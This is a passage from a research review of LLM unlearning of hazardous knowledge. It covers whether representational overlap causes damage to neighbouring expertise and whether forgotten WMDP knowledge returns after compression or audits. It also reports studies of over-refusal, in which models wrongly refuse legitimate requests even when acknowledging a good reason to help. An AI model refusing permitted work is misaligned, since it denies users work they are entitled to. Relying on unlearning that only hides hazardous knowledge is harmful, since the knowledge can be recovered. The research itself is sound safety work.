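Researchers who measure overlap usually assume that it causes the damage unlearning does to expertise in neighbouring subjects. If they are right, a developer could measure overlap before unlearning, avoid the edits likely to do the most harm, and perhaps train models to have less overlap. But if overlap only accompanies the damage, reducing it might not reduce the side effects. Measured overlap could still help predict side effects in familiar cases, but those predictions could fail with a new unlearning method or a new kind of model.

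In one sense, overlap must cause the side effects, because unlearning can harm retained knowledge only by changing weights that this knowledge depends on. For a small enough step, the retain gradient and the weight change together determine the damage. But researchers usually measure overlap in activations or subject matter, and it is an open question whether that is a good guide to the sharing that causes the harm.

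### Damage fades with distance

Su and colleagues ran the largest test of how damage spreads. They used 100 forget sets covering ten Wikipedia topics and unlearned each set from both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their methods were gradient ascent, UNDIAL and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which lowers the probability of the forgotten text relative to the original model.

With gradient ascent on Llama, average perplexity rose to 5.2 times its original value on the forget set, 3.8 times on other passages from the same topic, and 2.4 times on the other nine topics. The order was the same for every combination of model and method, although NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity on the forget set by only 5% to 65%.

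The averages for gradient ascent on Llama imply a damage ratio (damage outside the forget set relative to damage within it, on a logarithmic scale) of about 0.81 for text on the same topic and 0.54 for text on other topics. So on this scale, text with no particular connection to what the model was forgetting was damaged more than half as much as the forget set itself. Shared knowledge of a subject can't explain that damage. Gradient ascent had no retain set to limit side effects, and it probably damaged the model's general ability to predict English.

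Su and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions on the same passages to check whether the higher perplexity meant lost knowledge. After gradient ascent, Llama's accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics. The order is again the same, but accuracy fell only 0.7 points more on the same topic than on other topics.

How well the texts alone predicted the damage ratio depended on the language model and the method. The 71% for gradient ascent on Llama was the best result from three regression models on the final topic, but a developer would have to choose a regression model before seeing those results. The table shows the final-topic result for the regression model that did best in cross-validation, which left each topic out of the training data in turn.

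| Model and method | Variance explained in cross-validation | Variance explained on the final topic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 82% | 57% |
| Llama, NPO | 82% | 56% |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 85% | 82% |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 87% | 50% |
| Qwen, NPO | 53% | 51% |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 83% | 87% |

These figures are rough because there was only one final topic, but they are good enough to help a developer decide which forget sets to examine first. The strongest single feature was the distance between the average embeddings of the forget set and the evaluation set. The evaluation set suffered less damage when the two were further apart. Features of this kind explained only part of the predictor's success. On Llama, a version restricted to them ranked the damage less accurately than the full version for gradient ascent (a rank correlation of 0.43 against 0.54) and NPO (0.35 against 0.56),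 though about equally well for UNDIAL. Elsewhere the paper reports much higher rank correlations, up to 0.93 for gradient ascent, so only the comparison between the two versions is safe to use.

The predictor takes little compute because its embeddings came from a separate model, but this also means its success isn't evidence about overlap inside the unlearned model. Unlearning might reduce performance on similar texts together because the model stores their content in the same place, or because they share wording that unlearning suppresses.

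In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern around hazardous biology. They reduced the WMDP biology questions to 584 topics, found the Wikipedia articles closest to each, and used a language model to write roughly 353,000 multiple-choice questions on them. They tested eight versions of Llama-3-8B, each made with a different unlearning method. Accuracy fell most on questions about the articles closest to the hazardous topics and less on those further away, though a few methods left it low at every distance.

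Two findings from Rinberg and colleagues complicate the case for overlap as the cause. Accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the same topics. Removing knowledge of a topic should have lowered accuracy similarly on both, so the methods seem to have suppressed particular phrasings. And when they repeated the tests on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, the curves of damage against distance were nearly identical. They conclude that the side effects are a property of the unlearning method, not the model. If overlap inside the model controlled the damage, we might expect models from different developers to differ more, unless training on similar text gives them all much the same overlap.

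### Similarity inside the model

Other studies measured closeness in the model's own representations. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) had models forget single facts, such as that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, while keeping others, such as that he was a physicist. It took the kept facts from distant parts of a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by their relationships, so that a model couldn't infer the forgotten fact from them.

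They then ranked the kept facts by how similar their representations were to those of the forgotten facts. The least similar quarter had an average cosine similarity of 0.48, and after unlearning the model gave the right answers to those questions a probability of 0.85. The most similar quarter had an average similarity of 0.61, and the probability was 0.75. Facts can therefore be far apart in a knowledge graph but close together in the model, and unlearning seems to damage the closer ones more.

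The ten-point gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dahal and colleagues don't report each quarter's score before unlearning. The model may have already scored lower on the most similar quarter. They also report an average of 0.852 across all the kept facts after using their own method on Llama-3-8B. If that average comes from the same run as the ten-point gap, the two middle quarters must have averaged about 0.90, so retention did not fall steadily as similarity rose.

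They offer a short proof of why neighbours should be affected. Suppose that a change in the weights of size $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$ moves the representation $z_i$ of a forgotten fact by $\Delta z_i$. If $L$ limits how quickly the effect of the change can vary from one place in the representation space to another, then the representation $z_j$ of another fact must move by at least

$$\lVert\Delta z_j\rVert \geq \lVert\Delta z_i\rVert - L\,\lVert z_j - z_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert.$$

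For example, if the forgotten fact moves by 10 and $L\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$ is 2, a fact at a distance of 3 must move by at least 4. At a distance of 5 or more, the proof no longer guarantees any movement. Dahal and colleagues point out that this holds for any change to the weights, not just unlearning. The bound is only a minimum, so distant facts might move just as far, and a representation can move without the model losing the fact. The proof gives a reason to expect close neighbours to move, but it doesn't establish that they are damaged more than other facts.

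In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that the kept examples nearest the forget set in representation space changed most after unlearning, so they gave those examples more weight in the retain set. On Llama-3-8B, this raised the score for neighbouring knowledge from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, compared with 87.6 before unlearning. The forgetting scores barely changed.

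So a measure of closeness can help a developer protect neighbouring knowledge even if nobody has shown that closeness causes the damage. The improvement doesn't show this either, because the test questions were about neighbouring facts, and more training on such facts would probably help no matter what had made them fragile.

### What the theorems add

In a simple enough model, researchers can work out the cause of side effects exactly. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* does this by comparing an unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the deleted example. This is fairer than comparing the model before and after unlearning, because a retrained model might also get worse at similar inputs, and that decline would not be a side effect of unlearning.

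For linear regression, the paper proves that after gradient ascent on a deleted example $x_f$, the extra squared error on a retained example $x_q$ is approximately

$$c\,\sigma^2\,(x_q \cdot x_f)^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in the data and $c$ depends on the deleted example and the number and size of the steps, but not on $x_q$. If all the inputs have length one, an example with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the deleted one suffers four times as much extra error as an example with a similarity of 0.4. Alignment is a cause here in the plainest sense, because turning $x_q$ towards $x_f$ and changing nothing else increases the damage. But linear regression uses fixed features, whereas unlearning changes a language model's features as it proceeds.

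The paper also analyzes methods that train a model on random labels for the deleted examples. In logistic regression, this training damages predictions on another input through the part of that input that lies in the span of the deleted examples. The paper proves that training on the whole retain set at the same time can restore the retrained model's predictions on every retained example, but not on new inputs that partly lie in that span. If language models behave similarly, a retain set of virology papers would protect the knowledge in those papers better than other knowledge of virology.

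The experiments used image classifiers. After a network unlearned the handwritten digit 9, its accuracy fell most on the digits it represented as most like a 9. In a harder test, a network that recognises a hundred kinds of object had to unlearn half of its training images of couches. The table shows its accuracy on couches afterwards. SalUn trains selected weights on random labels. The paper's own method, the "local teacher", replaces those labels with the predictions of a small network trained on the retained images most like the deleted ones.

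| Version | Deleted couches | Retained couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the deleted images | 47.4% | 99.7% | 49.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6% | 66.6% | 31.0% |
| SalUn | 67.2% | 81.2% | 43.0% |
| Local teacher | 53.4% | 97.4% | 43.0% |

On new images, gradient ascent scored only 2.5 points below the retrained network across all hundred classes, but almost 19 points below it on couches.

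The comparison between SalUn and the local teacher is the most direct evidence on whether overlap causes the side effects. Both methods started from the same network, with the same overlap between deleted and retained couches. The local teacher came closer to the retrained network on the deleted images and did much less damage to the retained ones. Overlap evidently determines where the damage occurs, but the amount of damage also depends on how wrong the new training signal is. SalUn's random labels are very wrong, since a network that had never seen the deleted couches would still recognise about half of them. This helps explain why different methods can have such different side effects on the same model.

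### A link that changes sign

*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* found that the direction of overlap's effect depends on the unlearning method, at least for the facts a model is supposed to forget. The correlation between a fact's connections and its recall averaged between 0.16 and 0.33 after WHP, which trains a model to give generic answers instead of the real ones, but between −0.14 and −0.25 after gradient ascent with a drift penalty. The correlations are weak (−0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variance), but the change of sign was consistent.

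The paper argues that the relationship is causal, because changing a prompt's entanglement score changed recall. The researchers rewrote low-scoring prompts to name more people or things connected with the answer. This raised recall from 11% to 69% after WHP but reduced it from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. Lowering the score of high-scoring prompts had the opposite effects.

This intervention changed the question but not the model's internal structure. Naming a particular bill when asking about a senator gives the model a clue, which should help if the knowledge is still there. It could also trigger suppression that gradient ascent had attached to such names. The score comes from a graph of which names appear together in the source texts, not from activations. The experiment therefore shows that wording affects recall after unlearning, but doesn't test whether shared representations cause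 damage.

The study also measured how much knowledge of the forgotten subject survived, not how much damage was done to knowledge the model was meant to keep. The direction has been more consistent for retained knowledge, where damage declined with distance from the forgotten subject under all three methods that Su and colleagues tested and all eight in *RippleBench*. Still, given the reversal, an overlap score checked with one unlearning method may not be reliable with another.

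### Changing the data or the method

The outcome of unlearning depends on the model, the data and the algorithm. Wybitul and colleagues point out that earlier tests of entanglement kept the model fixed and varied either the data or the algorithm. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026), for example, varied the data, and found unlearning harder when the forget and retain texts were closer in meaning. But texts closer in meaning also share more words, and that alone may keep a method from distinguishing them.

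*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) introduces an unlearning algorithm that avoids disturbing representations common to harmful and harmless text. On WMDP, it disrupted general performance about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods. This fits well with the claim that overlap causes the side effects, but the algorithm also differs from earlier ones in other ways.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes an addition to existing unlearning methods that pushes the activations of forget texts away from those of retain texts. In the best case, it cut an overlap score by 88%, from 92.2 to 11.1, without harming retained knowledge. But the unlearning itself lowered the score, so the result isn't evidence that a model with less overlap to begin with would have had milder side effects. RMU also pushes the two kinds of activations apart,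 and in its first tests it severely damaged performance on virology.

A sensible internal measure can still be a poor guide to intervention. Causal tracing tries to locate a fact in a model by finding which activations restore the right answer after noise is added to the input. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that, after accounting for the choice of layer, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance in how well edits worked, although researchers had expected edits to work best at the locations it identified. *LACUNA* (2026) cites a similar finding for unlearning, where success did not depend causally on targeting the weights that localization methods select. Overlap could also have been a poor guide to intervention, so testing it required changing the model itself.

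### Changing the model

Wybitul and colleagues provided that test in September 2026. They trained six models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same English Wikipedia articles. Biology was the subject to forget. Medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment made up the adjacent set, and everything else was the retain set.

SGTM confines what a model learns from biology articles to a small reserved set of weights. The researchers used it for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each model's training steps, and any ordinary training came first. They did not mix SGTM and ordinary steps throughout training, because absorption would then have separated biology strongly even at a low share of SGTM steps. They never deleted the reserved weights, because they were using SGTM only to vary the overlap.

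VES, MMD and the sliced Wasserstein distance all showed that the overlap had changed, with biology moving away from the other subjects as the share of SGTM rose. Most of the change came between 40% and 60% SGTM, so the six models effectively form two groups, one with more overlap and one with less. Biology moved about two-thirds as far from the adjacent subjects as from the retained ones.

As a control, the researchers measured the separation between the retained and adjacent subjects, which SGTM had treated alike. This separation also grew, but only a quarter to a third as much. They suspect that absorption caused the increase, since articles on medicine and chemistry contain some unlabelled biology.

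They then applied RMU and two other unlearning methods to every model:

- Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on biology and lowers it on retained text, concentrating on the words the model predicts most confidently.
- Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains on retained text while pushing the weights as far as possible from their starting values.

The methods used no information about how the models had been trained, and never trained on the adjacent subjects. The researchers tried four to six settings of each method and ran each setting five times. They compared the models at the point where each model's loss on biology had risen by 0.4 from its starting value, a rise of about 49% in perplexity. The table shows the side effects in the model trained without SGTM, relative to those in the models with the least overlap.

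| Method | Cost to retained subjects | Cost to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times as high | about 4 times as high |
| WDR | about 1.3 times as high, with overlapping errors | higher, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | about 4 times as high | no clear order |

The WGA result is the most convincing. The model without SGTM had the worst side effects at every level of forgetting, and the six models fell into the same two groups as on the overlap measures. The adjacent subjects followed the same pattern, although nothing in the unlearning process protected them.

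The effect may be small under WDR because the method uses no biology text, so it has no forgetting signal that could spread from biology to similar subjects. It changes all the weights and relies on retained text to repair the damage.

The fourfold difference under RMU is weaker evidence than it appears. RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to retained subjects as WDR, so the difference was very small in absolute terms. The model with 20% SGTM also did about as well as the models with the least overlap, although its overlap was close to the ordinary model's. On the adjacent subjects, Wybitul and colleagues found no order among the models. They think the damage was too small to reveal one, not that overlap had no effect.

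### How far the causal evidence goes

This experiment removes the main weakness of the correlational studies. All six models learned from the same articles, and the same texts were used for unlearning, so similar wording can't explain why unlearning damaged one model four times as much as another. The difference must come from how the models had learned biology, and overlap is the obvious candidate.

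Overlap isn't the only possible explanation for the side effects, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. SGTM is designed to control where a model stores a subject, so the models with less overlap also had more of their biology in a few reserved weights. Gradient ascent may have done less damage because it could concentrate its changes there. SGTM also affects how much biology a model learns. Shilov and colleagues found that a model trained with SGTM throughout was weak at biology even before they deleted anything. Wybitul and colleagues measured every change from the model's own starting point, but a rise of 0.4 may be easier to achieve with fewer side effects in a model that knows less. The order of training could matter too, because in models trained with more SGTM, the shared weights had gone longer without learning from biology articles.

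The study also used only one model at each setting, so repeating the unlearning five times captures chance variation in the unlearning but not in the original training. The division into two matching groups makes a chance result unlikely for WGA, but there is little evidence that each reduction in overlap brings a reduction in damage.

In *RippleBench*, changing the model made almost no difference. That is compatible with the SGTM results if ordinary models all have similar overlap and SGTM creates differences that ordinary training does not. Measuring overlap would then help little in choosing between existing models, but training models differently could reduce the side effects considerably. Nobody has tested this on a large model. The SGTM model has 254 million parameters, less than a twentieth as many as the smallest model in *RippleBench*.

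The result for adjacent subjects is the most relevant to dual-use knowledge, but it was clear for only one of the three methods. It was unclear for RMU, the method researchers have used most often on hazardous knowledge. The adjacent subjects were also whole fields, such as medicine and chemistry. The forget set included every biology article, so the experiment did not test whether a model could lose dangerous virology and keep the rest of biology.

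## Do the tests show that dangerous knowledge is gone?

Much of the evidence on overlap comes from the side effects of unlearning. If unlearning lowers a model's score on hazardous questions to chance and leaves its score on neighbouring questions unchanged, this suggests that the model stored the two kinds of knowledge separately, but only if the hazardous knowledge was removed. Unlearning may instead have stopped the model from expressing knowledge that its weights still hold. This can leave other knowledge undisturbed however much the two subjects share, so small side effects would then not be evidence about overlap.

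*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows the difference between hiding a feature and deleting it, using a small network that squeezes 16 features into four dimensions and then reconstructs them. The researchers gave two of the features, A and B, opposite directions along the same line, then tried two ways of making the network stop reporting B. Erasing B's direction more than doubled the error on A, from 0.020 to 0.046. Training the output for B to stay near zero left the error on A unchanged. Both methods made the output useless for telling whether B was present, but after the training a linear probe could still detect B in the network's activations, with a score of 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Anyone who checked only the outputs after this training would have seen complete forgetting with no side effects and wrongly inferred that A and B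 were represented separately.

The team had frozen the part of the network that represents the features, so B was bound to survive there. When they unfroze it and trained the network on the other features, the linear probe's score for B fell to 0.51, but a more flexible probe still scored 0.72. Knowledge can therefore end up between hidden and removed, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* includes such a middle level in its classification. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that language models behave the same way.

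Audits of language models have recovered much of the knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed, including hazardous biology from WMDP, as Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*

Researchers also disagree about what should count as removal. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased if no prompt can bring it back, and by that standard classes RMU as an erasure method, though it accepts that further training can restore some of the knowledge. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that make a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. They point out that WMDP doesn't define a set of training documents to delete, so a low score shows that the model has become worse at answering the questions, not that it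 matches a retrained model.

This doubt applies to several results reported as evidence of separability. CRISP did little damage to the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. That supports the second view if CRISP removed the hazardous knowledge, but it fits the third view equally well if CRISP only stopped the model from using it. SGTM is stronger evidence of removal, because its model had to relearn biology almost from the beginning. Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning hardly changed the multiple-choice scores on three of four models, which suggests that those models kept the knowledge.

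### Forgetting and compression

Developers often compress a model before releasing it. A common method, 4-bit quantization, rounds each weight to one of 16 levels, which cuts the memory needed to about a quarter. Compression should not add knowledge to a model, so if forgotten answers come back afterwards, the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B in *Forgetting That Sticks* (May 2026). They applied six existing unlearning methods to each of WMDP's three subjects and measured accuracy before and after compressing the models. They also tested their own method, MANSU. The table shows accuracy on hazardous questions before and after compression for two of the existing methods and for MANSU. Random guessing would give 25%.

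| Model and subject | Original | Gradient ascent | SimNPO | MANSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, biology | 76% | 26% → 31% | 25% → 25% | 43% → 39% |
| Llama, chemistry | 53% | 49% → 47% | 23% → 23% | 33% → 31% |
| Llama, security | 48% | 36% → 37% | 27% → 28% | 32% → 31% |
| Qwen, biology | 80% | 23% → 23% | 23% → 23% | 62% → 58% |
| Qwen, chemistry | 56% | 24% → 29% | 24% → 28% | 31% → 27% |
| Qwen, security | 54% | 36% → 38% | 27% → 40% | 50% → 46% |

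The results are more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. In the 36 combinations of six existing methods, three subjects and two models, accuracy rose after compression in 21, stayed the same in nine and fell in six. Only four of the rises were five points or more, and about half were 1.6 points or less, which Sadhu and colleagues treat as within measurement error.

One of those four, a version of SimNPO designed to protect retained knowledge, cut Qwen's accuracy on hazardous security questions from 53.7% to 33.3%, while the model's MMLU score fell only from 74.1% to 71.5%. After compression, accuracy on the hazardous questions rose to 44.3%, which reversed more than half of the loss. Without the compression test, the earlier scores would have looked like good evidence that the hazardous knowledge was separable.

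The proposed explanation is that most methods spread their changes thinly over billions of weights. In Llama, the rounding levels are at least about 0.00084 apart, and the existing methods changed a typical weight by 47 to 828 times less than that. Most weights therefore round to the same level as they did before unlearning. This can't be the whole explanation, because nearly all the forgetting would then vanish, and rounding restored only five of the 50 points that gradient ascent had removed from Llama's biology score. Part of the forgetting likely survives because the few weights that do round to a new level move much further than unlearning had moved them.

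MANSU makes fewer but larger changes. It first looks for the circuit behind the hazardous answers, meaning the parts of the network that contribute most to them, and confines its changes there. It then enlarges any change too small to survive rounding. To check whether an edit has dismantled the circuit or merely bypassed it, the team compares each connection's contribution $s_e$ before and after:

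$$\text{CAD} = \frac{\sum_e |s_e^{\text{before}} - s_e^{\text{after}}|}{\sum_e |s_e^{\text{before}}|}.$$

If three connections contribute 5, 3 and 2 before unlearning and 1, 1 and 0 afterwards, the changes add up to 8 out of an original total of 10, so the score is 0.8. LUNAR, a method that redirects the model's activations by editing a layer outside the circuit, scored 0.04 on Llama in biology, while MANSU scored 1.14. But SimNPO scored 1.43 and severely damaged the model's general ability, and MANSU still scored 0.74 when applied to a randomly chosen circuit. A low score is good evidence that an edit barely changed the circuit, but a high score could mean either targeted removal or general damage.

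The accuracy of MANSU-treated models on hazardous questions fell slightly further after compression in all six cases. The team interprets this as compression deepening the forgetting, but they didn't compress the original models for comparison, so rounding could have caused some of the drop even without unlearning. Llama also remained well above chance in biology after MANSU. Although its MMLU score fell only three points, its accuracy on WMDP biology questions it was supposed to retain fell from 76.3% to 52.3%.

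### Damage that general exams miss

A general exam like MMLU is poorly suited to detecting that kind of loss. If its 57 subjects all counted equally, a model that lost 26 points in virology, as Zephyr-7B did under RMU, would lose less than half a point overall. The virology questions are also introductory, so a model could pass them and still have lost the knowledge a virologist would want from it.

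In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for such losses. They define a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the forget set doesn't contain the answer. For RMU, they took keywords from 200 passages in the WMDP biology forget set and had a language model write harmless questions based on them. They also trained another model to search for questions, on any subject, that would make the unlearned model fail. A language model judge scored the answers from 1 to 10.

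| Test of Zephyr-7B | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| General subjects (MMLU) | 58.5% | 57.4% |
| Basic science (ARC-easy) | 81.3% | 81.2% |
| Questions from forget-set keywords, average score | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| Share of those answers given the lowest score | 0% | 45.7% |
| Questions found by searching, average score | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Share of those answers given the lowest score | 0% | 98.7% |

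The search kept only questions that had already produced the worst answers, so the 98.7% shows that such questions exist but not how common they are. The 45.7% is more informative because nobody chose the keyword questions for their difficulty. One question the unlearned model failed was about how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry.

Even the keyword test leaves out some of the legitimate expertise closest to the hazardous knowledge. Ko and colleagues started with 1,000 questions and kept 105, after discarding any that were invalid or that the forget set could help to answer. The papers in the forget set contain a lot of ordinary biology, so this filter excludes legitimate knowledge that appears in them, even though a virologist would consider losing it a side effect.

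The lowest-scoring answers were typically incomplete or gibberish, so it is unclear whether the model had lost the knowledge or could no longer express it. The same uncertainty applies to side effects on legitimate knowledge. A scientist who gets gibberish is no better off if the right answer is still in the weights, but someone estimating how far hazardous and legitimate knowledge overlap needs to know whether it is.

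The holes were hard to patch. Using another unlearning method, LLMU, the team added failed questions to the retain set, repeated the unlearning and searched for holes again. The share of keyword questions with the lowest score went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then to 65.2%, then to 27.6%. Training the unlearned model directly on the failed questions repaired those answers but brought back some harmful ones. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a follow-up on models that also process images, defines the holes as damage to the model's performance on harmless inputs that are close to the forget set in its representations. Because this definition already includes overlap, finding such holes isn't separate evidence that overlap causes them.

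### Multiple-choice facts and practical ability

Even if unlearning removes the answers to WMDP, how much danger that removes depends on how well the questions measure hazardous knowledge. By design, they ask about precursors to the hazard, and a model can get some of them right without knowing the subject. Farrell and colleagues found that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions. Their smaller model answered 172 of the biology questions correctly in every order of the options, and it could do the same for 39 of those without seeing the question. When O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer through shortcuts, 868 of the 1,273 biology questions remained.

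The security questions have similar problems. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* cites a question about the "maximum length" setting of a software testing tool, where the correct answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input. Whether a model remembers this doesn't reliably show whether it can find and exploit a flaw.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence of a gap between answering biology questions and helping someone do laboratory work. It reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 of them worked with only the internet, while 77 also had the leading language models of the time, without the usual safety classifiers. Participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus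 from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

Four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with cell culture, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 monitored steps, a larger proportion of them reached the step. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

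The result surprised people who knew the field. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 27% success with models and 12% without.

Their explanation is partly that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. The models also made mistakes, especially in choosing DNA sequences and materials for cloning. But so few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is decent evidence against a very large benefit to novices from the models of mid-2025, and weak evidence against a moderate one. It provides little evidence about trained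 biologists or newer models.

Results on computer-based tasks were very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices without them, and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. So a model can have excellent knowledge and help a novice answer expert questions without helping the novice as much at the laboratory bench.

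### Why an overlap of facts may not carry over

Planning an experiment, working out why it failed and writing an exploit all require general reasoning as well as facts. Removing specialist facts may leave that reasoning intact, and users can sometimes supply the missing information themselves. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use a specialist abstract when it was in the prompt, and someone looking for a flaw in a program can usually give the model the program. A low measured overlap between hazardous and ordinary facts could therefore greatly understate the overlap between the corresponding abilities.

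Tests of isolated facts don't measure whether a model can carry out a task. This limitation matters more with agents, which can increasingly carry out some biological design workflows themselves, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. That removes part of the difficulty a novice has in using a model's advice.

A small loss of facts may also harm performance on practical work more than it lowers exam scores. If a task depends on 20 independent facts and a model has a 95% chance of knowing each, it knows all of them about 36% of the time. At 85%, that falls to about 4%. Real tasks are more forgiving, since a model can look things up or notice a mistake. But the same arithmetic applies to vaccine researchers and attackers, so a ten-point drop on an exam in a neighbouring subject could matter a great deal to a specialist.

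The internal measures have the same limitation. Researchers usually compute them while a model reads papers or answers short questions. Nobody has established that the same features and weights matter when the model works through a long problem and revises its plan as results come in.

### What stronger evidence would require

Better evidence that a developer had separated the two kinds of knowledge would first show that the hazardous knowledge stays lost. The model should still fail at hazardous tasks after compression and after further training, and it should resemble a model that never saw the hazardous texts, if one exists. Vetted specialists should test it on open-ended tasks as well as multiple-choice questions.

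The same model would then need to pass tests of expert work in neighbouring fields, such as interpreting an unfamiliar virology result or confirming that a patch has closed a vulnerability. These tests should be as difficult as the hazardous ones and score each specialism separately, so that strong results in genetics can't hide a collapse in virology. Existing studies meet parts of this standard. SGTM and data filtering produced the more durable losses of hazardous knowledge, but Shilov and colleagues measured neighbouring knowledge by how well a small model predicted Wikipedia text, and O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their test of ordinary biology.

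Laboratory trials could help, and they are not prohibitively expensive. One trial cost $1.9 million, within the range of leading biology benchmarks, according to a post by one of its researchers for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Choosing what to compare is harder. If novices do no measurably better with the original model than with the internet alone, testing them with an unlearned model can't show whether the unlearning made a difference. A useful trial would need participants skilled enough to benefit from the original model, and would have to test whether the unlearned one still helped them with legitimate work.

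## What overlap implies for removal and for refusal

A developer can remove hazardous knowledge precisely, and legitimate users will hardly notice, if that knowledge shares little with neighbouring expertise. If the two share a lot, removal makes the model less useful to everyone who needs the expertise, including vaccine researchers and the people who defend networks. Refusal keeps the expertise but leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model, so the model or a separate filter has to infer from each request whether the person asking means harm.

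The harm that removal does to legitimate users depends partly on how many people need the knowledge the model loses. A developer might accept damage to a narrow area of virology that a few hundred specialists use, but not to the security knowledge that most programmers rely on.

Overlap also limits refusal, but here the overlap is between requests rather than in the model's weights. An exam question about viral proteins and a request for help making a virus spread faster may draw on the same knowledge and still be easy to tell apart, so refusal can work where removal would do a lot of damage. But a defender checking that a patch holds and an attacker looking for a way in may send exactly the same words, and a refusal rule based only on those words can't distinguish between them.

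If attackers are rare, most of the requests that even a fairly accurate filter blocks will come from legitimate users. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests about a dual-use subject come from attackers, and a filter blocks 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It blocks nine requests from attackers and about 500 from legitimate users. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm one of the nine could have led to.

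### How models represent harmfulness and refusal

Some mistaken refusals may happen even though the model represents the request as harmless. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the instruction. Activations at the end of the instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt clustered by whether the model refused, so harmful requests that the model accepted were grouped with harmless ones.

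The researchers computed a harmfulness direction as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions. Shifting a harmless request's activations along this direction made models refuse it, but so did shifting them along the refusal direction. To tell the two apart, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Shifting along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while shifting along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

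The second half of that result, the unchanged "No", is weaker evidence than the first because "No" might also begin a refusal. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers agreed that their refusal direction may simply elicit refusal words. The model could therefore have kept answering "No" because it still represented the request as harmless, or because the push along that direction favoured negative replies. The switch to "Certainly" is harder to explain as a push toward negative replies.

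If the distinction holds, developers could reduce mistaken refusals by making a model's behaviour follow its representation of harm more closely. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the two directions, and reports that it improves safety without reducing general ability. However, the approach is limited by how accurately the model represents harm, and a model can't represent an intention that the request doesn't reveal.

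Behavioural evidence also suggests that a model can recognise a good reason to help and still refuse. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models refused 75.4% of the time, and often discussed what was wrong with the rule before declining. These requests involved breaking rules, unlike a scientist's ordinary question, but a model could similarly acknowledge a scientist's explanation and then decline to help.

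Mistaken refusals may also need different corrections for different kinds of work. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as translating or classifying alarming sentences. The requests it wrongly refused had activations close to those of answered requests for the same task. The direction for wrongful refusals varied by task and had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for proper ones. Suppressing the general refusal direction therefore reduced proper refusals more than wrongful ones, whereas steering each task separately eliminated the wrongful refusals and kept more of the proper ones. If subjects differ as these tasks did, a correction for virology might not reduce wrongful refusals much in computer security. However, the study covered one small model and didn't compare scientific subjects.

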